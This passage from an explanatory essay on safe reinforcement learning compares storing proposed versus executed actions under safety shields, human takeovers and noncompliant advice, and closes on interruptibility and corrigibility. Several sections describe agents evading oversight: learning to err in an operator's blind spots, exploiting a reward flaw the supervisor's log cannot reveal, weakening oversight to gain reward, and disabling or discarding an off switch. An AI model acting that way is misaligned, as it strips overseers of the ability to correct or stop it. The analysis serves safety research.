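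Langlois and Everitt's choice is rare in this literature. Of the 20 earlier papers in Krasowski and colleagues' overview of general methods, eight store the proposed action unchanged, six add a penalty, and two store the executed action. The remaining four use a special algorithm, shield only the finished policy, or do not specify which action they record.

One of the two exceptions is an early paper on shielding by Alshiekh and colleagues (2018). Their agent submits a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one or, if none on the list is safe, a random safe action. They store the executed action and suggest also storing the proposed one to get more training data from each step.

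### The benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared the records on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a quadrotor at a fixed position. Their main comparison uses the quadrotor, which moves in two dimensions and is subject to random disturbances. They trained five algorithms with ten random seeds each. Three were off-policy (TD3, SAC and deep Q-learning), and two were versions of PPO, a common on-policy policy gradient method.

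All shielded agents stayed safe during training, while the unshielded ones did not. The choice of record had these effects on reward, averaged over the five algorithms:

| Record | With random replacement | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | better than with projection | clearly worse than with replacement |
| Proposed action with a penalty | best | best |
| Executed action | worse than the plain proposal | better than the plain proposal |
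| Both | worse than the plain proposal | better than the plain proposal |

The penalty also led to the fewest interventions, and agents trained with it earned more than the average unshielded agent.

These averages mix on-policy and off-policy algorithms, so they don't test the advice about the two groups. The benchmark also cannot show the main advantage of storing executed actions. Krasowski and colleagues study shields that guarantee safety in both training and operation, so they measured performance with the shield in place. In the crossing example, such a test would give 2 for the robot that stores executed actions and 4 for the one that stores proposals. The ranking would reverse only in a test without the override.

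### Projection can lose the best safe action

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that an agent with correct values can still act badly under a projecting shield. For example, a car might be behind a parked van. Steering 0.6 to the right takes it past the van and has value 10, steering 0.5 to the left takes it around the other side and has value 6, and steering 0.2 to the right leaves it stuck and has value 1. If a cyclist on the right makes steering more than 0.2 in that direction unsafe, an agent that picks the highest-valued action still proposes 0.6 to the right. The shield reduces this to 0.2, which has value 1, even though the best safe action, steering 0.5 to the left, has value 6.

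Their remedy is to search only the safe actions for the highest value, both when acting and when computing the Q-learning target, as in the factory scheduling program described earlier. Sarsa's target needs no change, because the restricted search ensures that the next action it uses is always safe.

Krasowski and colleagues summarise the paper by Gros and colleagues as finding that Q-learning needs no adaptation if the learner uses the naive record. Gros and colleagues conclude that projection is generally harmful in Q-learning. The two statements are compatible if they refer to different records. Gros and colleagues assume values that are correct for safe, executed actions. If the car stored its proposals instead, the value of proposing 0.6 would fall to 1, and the car would learn to steer left.

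For policy gradients, they find that a program needs to record both actions. When the policy is random, the update must use the proposed action for the score, as in REINFORCE, and the executed action to estimate how good the outcome was.

When the policy is deterministic, the update has to account for how the shield limits changes in the executed action. If a shield limits a robot's speed to 50, raising the proposed speed from 60 to 70 does not change the executed speed. Gros and colleagues therefore multiply the gradient by a matrix that removes the directions the shield blocks, and they prove that the gradient estimate is generally biased without this matrix.

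Many unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action and so to the same reward, a problem that Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. For example, the robot gets the same reward for proposing 60 as for proposing 90. If the shield is part of the environment, the value network learns the effect of proposals from data. If the shield is the last layer of the policy, the gradient passes through it and loses every component that the projection blocks.

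In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the shield was part of the policy than when it was part of the environment. With suitable remedies, however, putting the shield in the policy worked as well or better across a range of tasks. The usual remedy for a shield in the environment is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. At 0.1 per unit of speed, the penalty would be 1 for a proposal of 60 and 4 for a proposal of 90, which would favour proposals closer to 50. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier comparisons, including one on quadrotor hardware, in which such penalties often worked better than constant penalties or none.

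A penalty of this kind may also reduce dependence on the shield, because the robot learns to propose something close to 50. Without the penalty, it might keep proposing 90 and would drive at 90 if somebody switched off the speed limit.

The penalty can be a separate term in the training objective instead of part of the reward. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, used such a term to favor policies that need fewer corrections. They trained simulated four-legged robots with PPO and a shield that makes the smallest correction it estimates to be sufficient. The robots had fewer catastrophic failures than ordinary PPO agents under noise, pushes and uneven ground, and their returns stayed competitive. But the shield was also active during deployment, so this result doesn't show how well the policy would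 walk without it.

### Executed actions for learning a model

An algorithm that learns a model of the environment needs the executed action, even if its policy learns from the proposed one. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) uses both actions in one algorithm. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning that also learns a model of the environment and uses it for extra training.

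Their agent starts with a table of values that it learned without a shield. As long as the greedy policy is safe for the next N steps, it follows this table. Otherwise, it makes a temporary copy for the states it could soon reach and practises there:

1. Pick a state and a proposed action.
2. Let the shield turn the proposal into a safe action.
3. Look up the result of the safe action in the model.
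4. Update the temporary table at the proposed action.

The agent then selects its real action from the temporary table, and the shield checks it again. After the step, the program stores the result in the model under the executed action.

The model has to predict what an action does, while the temporary table has to predict what the agent will get for proposing it. If the delivery robot worked this way, its original table would keep the value of 10 for crossing and the temporary one would contain 2. The robot could take the detour while the safety system was active and cross once the system was removed, which neither of the simpler robots can do.

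Jin and colleagues argue that the temporary table converges to the best values under the shield if the model is complete, the environment doesn't change and N is large enough to cover every reachable state. They report that much shorter horizons were sometimes enough to find the best path in their gridworlds. But the method depends on knowing how the shield will react, and a human overseer's reactions would be harder to simulate.

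Recording the executed action is even more important if the program uses its data to improve the shield. Suppose an action causes a fall 30% of the time, and the shield's limit is 20%. The shield replaces the action every time, and nobody falls. If the program counted these outcomes under the proposed action, its estimate of the risk would drop towards 0, and the next version of the shield would allow the action.

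*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error with a mask. Its Q-learning agent takes the best action that the shield allows, so the action it chooses is also the one it executes. The program counts how often each action leads to each next state, estimates a range for every transition probability, and recalculates the shield from these ranges.

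The data then contain nothing new about actions the shield forbids. If the estimated risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, so the range may never narrow. An optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows the action, so the agent can learn the true risk but may have accidents while doing so.

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, also rebuild a shield from recorded transitions, in environments with continuous states. Their shield allows only actions after which the system can probably stay safe for a given number of steps. Their theorem covers a set of states fixed in advance and requires independent data for each stage of the calculation, so it does not automatically cover a shield that a program keeps updating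 with the same data. They describe that use as a practical template.

### When a person takes over

A human operator who takes the controls of a robot also replaces its action, usually with a good one. Suppose the driver of the toy car from the first section always corrects at the edge of the lane. If the car records its proposed actions, proposing to hold and proposing to correct at the edge both lead back to the middle with a reward of 0, so both have a value of 2. The car therefore doesn't learn to prefer correcting, and it may leave the road on its first trip without the driver.

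If the driver misses one correction in ten, the value of proposing to hold falls to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−10) = 0.8. A car that stores proposed actions then learns to prefer correcting, but only by a margin of 1.2. A car that stores executed actions learns from the same misses that holding is worth −10 and correcting is worth 2, a difference of 12.

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) let a person take over while robot arms learned tasks such as inserting memory modules and fitting a timing belt. Their program stores the executed action. It puts the human's actions in both a demonstration buffer and a general experience buffer, and the robot's own actions only in the general one. Takeovers became rarer during training, and after one to two and a half hours the policies succeeded in nearly every trial without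 human help.

Luo, Xu and colleagues use a learning rule that resembles virtual Sarsa, because its target uses the action that the robot's current policy would take next. A rescue by the operator therefore doesn't directly raise the value of the mistake that made it necessary. They still warn operators against long takeovers that finish the task for the robot, because these can make the value network overestimate values early in training.

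Other methods use the takeover itself as a training signal. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, store both the human's action and the action it replaced. They train the value network towards 1 for the first and −1 for the second, and need no other reward. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLIF*, give a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for all other steps. The robot can outperform its operator because it learns from the operator's decision to step in and doesn't have to copy what the operator does next.

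The only goal of a robot trained this way is to avoid takeovers. If operators step in whenever the robot does badly, this teaches it the task. But if they miss some mistakes, for example because a camera has a blind spot, the robot could learn to make its mistakes there. Here the reward directly creates the adversarial state incentive from the earlier sections.

The number of takeovers is therefore a poor measure of what a robot has learned. It can fall because the robot is more skilful, because it avoids situations where people step in, or because the operator is more tolerant. Tests without an operator, like those of Luo, Xu and colleagues, can at least show whether the robot still needs help. The delivery robot that stores its proposals is eventually overridden almost never, because it takes the detour, and it would keep taking the detour after the safety system was removed.

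## When should a designer want the override to be ignored?

The delivery robot that stores executed actions loses reward while the safety system keeps stopping it, but does better once the system is gone. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether the modification will continue after training and on why it exists. An overseer may step in because the agent is still learning, or because the designer does not fully trust the reward function.

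### An overseer who leaves after training

A designer has the clearest reason to want overrides ignored when the overseer is present only during training, like the toy car's safety driver. If the car ignores the corrections and some of its mistakes still get through, it learns the values that will apply when it drives alone. However, it earns less reward during training and attempts more mistakes.

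This works because the car's reward function already penalises leaving the road. In Simulation-Oversight, by contrast, the supervisor blocks something that earns reward. A Q-learning agent trained there would exploit the flaw in Real as soon as the supervisor left. The empirical Sarsa and UH-CMA-ES agents would also exploit it whenever they reached Real, so choosing a different algorithm would not fix the reward function.

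### Failures the overseer can see

Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably the best of the four algorithms in Simulation-Oversight, although they earn the least, because they make the fault in the reward function obvious. The following numbers are averages for 100 episodes with the learned policies and no exploration:

| Policy | Forced aborts | Exploits in Real | Return per episode |
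|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | 90 | 0 | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 10 | 0 | 0.6 |
| UH-CMA-ES | 0 | 90 | 2.7 |
| Honest policy | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

A designer who reads only the supervisor's log can't tell the UH-CMA-ES agent from an honest one. The Q-learning agent sets off the alarm in nine episodes out of ten, which is a good reason to examine the reward function. A return of 2.7 should also look suspicious, because no honest policy can earn more than 1.8, but designers rarely know that limit outside toy problems.

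An agent that ignores overrides, however, reveals only what the supervisor can detect. If the simulation lacked the flaw, the Q-learning agent would complete the task there and exploit the flaw in reality, and the log would be empty. Somebody also has to read the log, because an automatic filter that silently replaces actions for months can hide a faulty reward function as well as a deceptive policy can.

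Although its attempts stay visible, the Q-learning agent earns 4.4 units less per episode than the honest policy until somebody changes the reward function. It also never stops attempting the overridden action, so safety depends entirely on the override. If an agent attempts a dangerous action 1,000 times a day and the filter misses one attempt in 10,000, there will be an accident about every ten days. The convergence theorems depend on such misses because they require coverage. Ignoring the override therefore makes most sense where an attempt that gets past the filter does little damage and somebody is ready to act on the alarms.

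### An overseer who stays

If the override is permanent, ignoring it can mean a permanent loss. Research on algorithmic advice gives some idea of the size of this loss. A doctor may receive a recommendation and do something else, so the recommendation is the proposed action and the treatment is the executed one. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, describe the result with an adherence level θ:

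π_eff = θ π_alg + (1 − θ) π_base

Here π_alg is the recommended policy, π_base is what the person would do without advice, and π_eff is what they actually do. The formula is the same as for a random actuator fault with probability 1 − θ. Ignoring overrides means recommending the policy that would be best if θ were 1.

In their main example, a new treatment brings a small immediate benefit of 0.1. Both treatments then lead to a state worth 1 per period if the doctor follows up correctly, but after the new treatment, a doctor acting on habit makes a mistake that leads to −1 per period. With a discount factor of 0.5, current practice returns 0.5, and the new treatment returns 0.55 if the doctor follows every recommendation. If she follows each one with probability θ = 0.9, the return is 0.455, which is worse than giving no advice. The new treatment is worth recommending only if θ is above 0.95.

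With a discount factor of 0.99, the mistake weighs far more, and the same 90% adherence lowers the return from 98.0 to 80.5. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any θ strictly between 0 and 1, some problem makes the loss as large as one likes (Proposition 4.1). But they also prove that in any given problem, the usual recommendations remain optimal if θ is close enough to 1 (Proposition 4.4). How close depends heavily on what people do without advice, as their simulations of two small problems show:

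| Problem | Behaviour without advice | Largest loss from ignoring overrides | No loss if θ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine maintenance | never repair | 13.34% | 0.88 |
| Drug treatment | always a low dose | 6.52% | 0.82 |
| Drug treatment | always a medium dose | 0.97% | 0.51 |
| Drug treatment | always a high dose | close to 0 | 0.20 |

A learner can avoid these losses by using Q-learning with stored proposals. Empirical Sarsa also works here, because the chance of an override is the same for every proposal.

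People may be more willing to follow some recommendations than others. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore lets θ, the probability that the person complies, depend on the state and the advice, and adds an option to give no advice. One of the paper's algorithms starts by assuming that the person always complies and lowers its estimates of θ as it observes refusals. It is told how the environment works and how the person behaves without advice, so it has to learn only θ. For episodes of H steps, the upper bound on the number of episodes it needs is smaller by a factor of H than the bound for a comparable general-purpose method. The paper also considers giving the agent a penalty β for each piece of advice. The agent then gives advice only if advising optimally from that point on is worth at least β more than leaving the person alone.

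When a person's response depends on the advice they receive, the advice may need to account for that response even in a single decision. Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, study a car that recommends an acceleration to its driver. Their algorithm adds noise to past records to protect privacy, then uses them to learn how drivers respond. In a simulation with synthetic driver data, it outperformed a recommendation that assumed full compliance.

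Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that higher adherence never lowers the best achievable return, as do Chen and colleagues. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet conclude that raising adherence is always beneficial, which is sensible for a hospital whose model has the right objective. If the reward function is faulty, the same result explains why an agent could gain by weakening its oversight, since fewer overrides can mean more of the wrong reward. A designer should therefore want the agent to adapt to a permanent overseer who merely executes good advice imperfectly. If the overseer is there to check the reward function, the designer may want the agent to ignore overrides even if it earns less reward.

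### When the overseer knows more than the agent

An overseer may also override the agent because of something the agent can't see. In this case, storing executed actions can give wrong values even for a world without overrides. Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016), in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, show this with bandits, which are decision problems without changing states. Suppose that a treatment lowers every patient's chance of a good outcome by 0.25. Half the patients are rich and always take it, and their chance falls from 1 to 0.75. The other half are poor and take it only if an algorithm recommends it, and their chance falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If the algorithm recommends the treatment half the time, it estimates these chances:

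| Action stored | Treatment | No treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Taken | 0.58 | 0.50 |

A learner that stores the treatment each patient took concludes that the harmful treatment works, because rich patients are healthier to begin with. The convergence theorems for MAMDPs don't cover this case, because they assume that the reward depends only on the state and the executed action. A safety driver who brakes mainly when she sees ice that the car's cameras miss could violate the same assumption, and the car may learn that braking leads to skidding.

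Storing recommendations is safer in this example, but it can slow learning. Della Penna and colleagues combined both kinds of record with a third that counts only patients who complied, and let another learning algorithm choose among them. They tested this with data from a trial of 19,422 stroke patients. In simulated trials of 10,000 patients, the combination produced 9.2 more survivors than random assignment, compared with 7.9 for the best method that used only recommendations. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 8.3 to 10.0 and 7.2 to 8.7. For the aspirin part, the researchers had to assume that patients who did not comply took the opposite treatment.

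Stirn and Jebara (2018), in *Thompson Sampling for Noncompliant Bandits*, explain why storing recommendations can slow learning. Suppose two treatments succeed 80% and 20% of the time, and patients switch to the other one in 20% of cases. The recommendations then succeed 68% and 32% of the time, so the learner needs more data to tell the treatments apart. Stirn and Jebara prove that with two actions, non-compliance never improves the guaranteed limit on lost reward for Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm. With more actions, it can improve or worsen the limit. They say a learner that stores its recommendations is "ignoring" non-compliance, but in Langlois and Everitt's sense that learner responds to overrides.

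One of their algorithms separately learns the reward from each executed action and how often each recommendation leads to that action. If patients stopped deviating, the algorithm could discard the second estimate and keep the first. As with the Dyna-Q method described earlier, the designer doesn't have to decide in advance whether the override will last. But the method still assumes that nothing hidden affects both the override and the reward.

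An override can also be evidence about the reward function. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes updating a clinical system's reward model whenever doctors override its recommendations. The aim is to make overrides rarer by having the recommendations reflect the doctors' judgement, rather than by making doctors more obedient. A designer could combine this with a policy that ignores overrides. In Simulation-Oversight, the forced aborts would then be evidence that Exploit deserves a lower reward, but the policy would have no incentive to avoid the aborts.

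### Damage and noise

A worn motor or a network with rounded weights usually stays that way after training, so ignoring its effects has little benefit. The exceptions are faults that somebody will repair before deployment and exploration noise that the designer will switch off. For example, a robot that learned to avoid using its weak arm would keep avoiding it after the repair.

The drawback is that the agent has no reason to avoid damaging itself, as the whisky experiment showed. A delivery robot might likewise wear out its motor on a rough track to save a little time.

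The same robot may also have a human overseer whose interventions it should ignore. Langlois and Everitt point out that an algorithm can handle both kinds of override correctly if the designer can treat one as an action modification and the other as a state transition. For this robot, the program could store the command that reached the motor, including any change the overseer made, even if the motor then failed to carry it out. The learned values would reflect the effects of the motor's faults but not those of the overseer's interventions. This works only if the overseer decides before seeing what the motor does and the fault depends only on the state and the command.

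### Indifference and corrigibility

An agent that ignores overrides has no reason to resist them, but it is not necessarily corrigible. A corrigible agent, as MIRI uses the term, also recognises that it is flawed or unfinished and helps its operators to correct it. A Q-learning agent does neither, and it leaves the off switch alone only because pressing the button that disables the switch brings no reward.

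A Q-learning agent has no incentive to prevent interruptions, but this does little to protect the off switch. In the Off-Switch gridworld, the route over the button that disables the switch is only 4 units worse than the direct route when nobody interrupts. If the designer placed an unrelated reward of 5 next to the button, the agent would take that route and disable the switch. If the shortest path crossed the button, the agent would disable the switch without any extra reward. If the switch were already broken, the agent would not take an extra step to repair it.

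In *Interruptibility*, a wiki article last edited in 2017, Yudkowsky raises two further objections to treating Orseau and Armstrong's work as a solution to the off-switch problem. First, their method changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it does not cover an AI that foresees being switched off and realises that it must keep running to achieve its goals. Second, a sufficiently advanced AI that knew about the code that makes it interruptible would have no reason to keep that code.

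The first objection applies to only some of the agents in the theory. It applies to an agent whose model of the world includes its own shutdown as an ordinary event. It does not apply to Orseau and Armstrong's history-based agent, which plans ahead but aims at the behaviour that would be best without further interruptions. The second objection is harder to answer, because all these theorems assume a fixed learning rule. None of the agents can choose to rewrite it, and nothing in their reward would make them protect it.

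MIRI presented interruptibility as only one part of corrigibility from the start, and Yudkowsky also describes it as a subproblem. MIRI compares interruptibility with utility indifference, an earlier proposal for agents that neither cause nor prevent changes to their final goals. With either approach, a neutral agent still needs a separate reason to keep its operators able to intervene. Hudson's bonus for accepting updates is one attempt to provide that reason.
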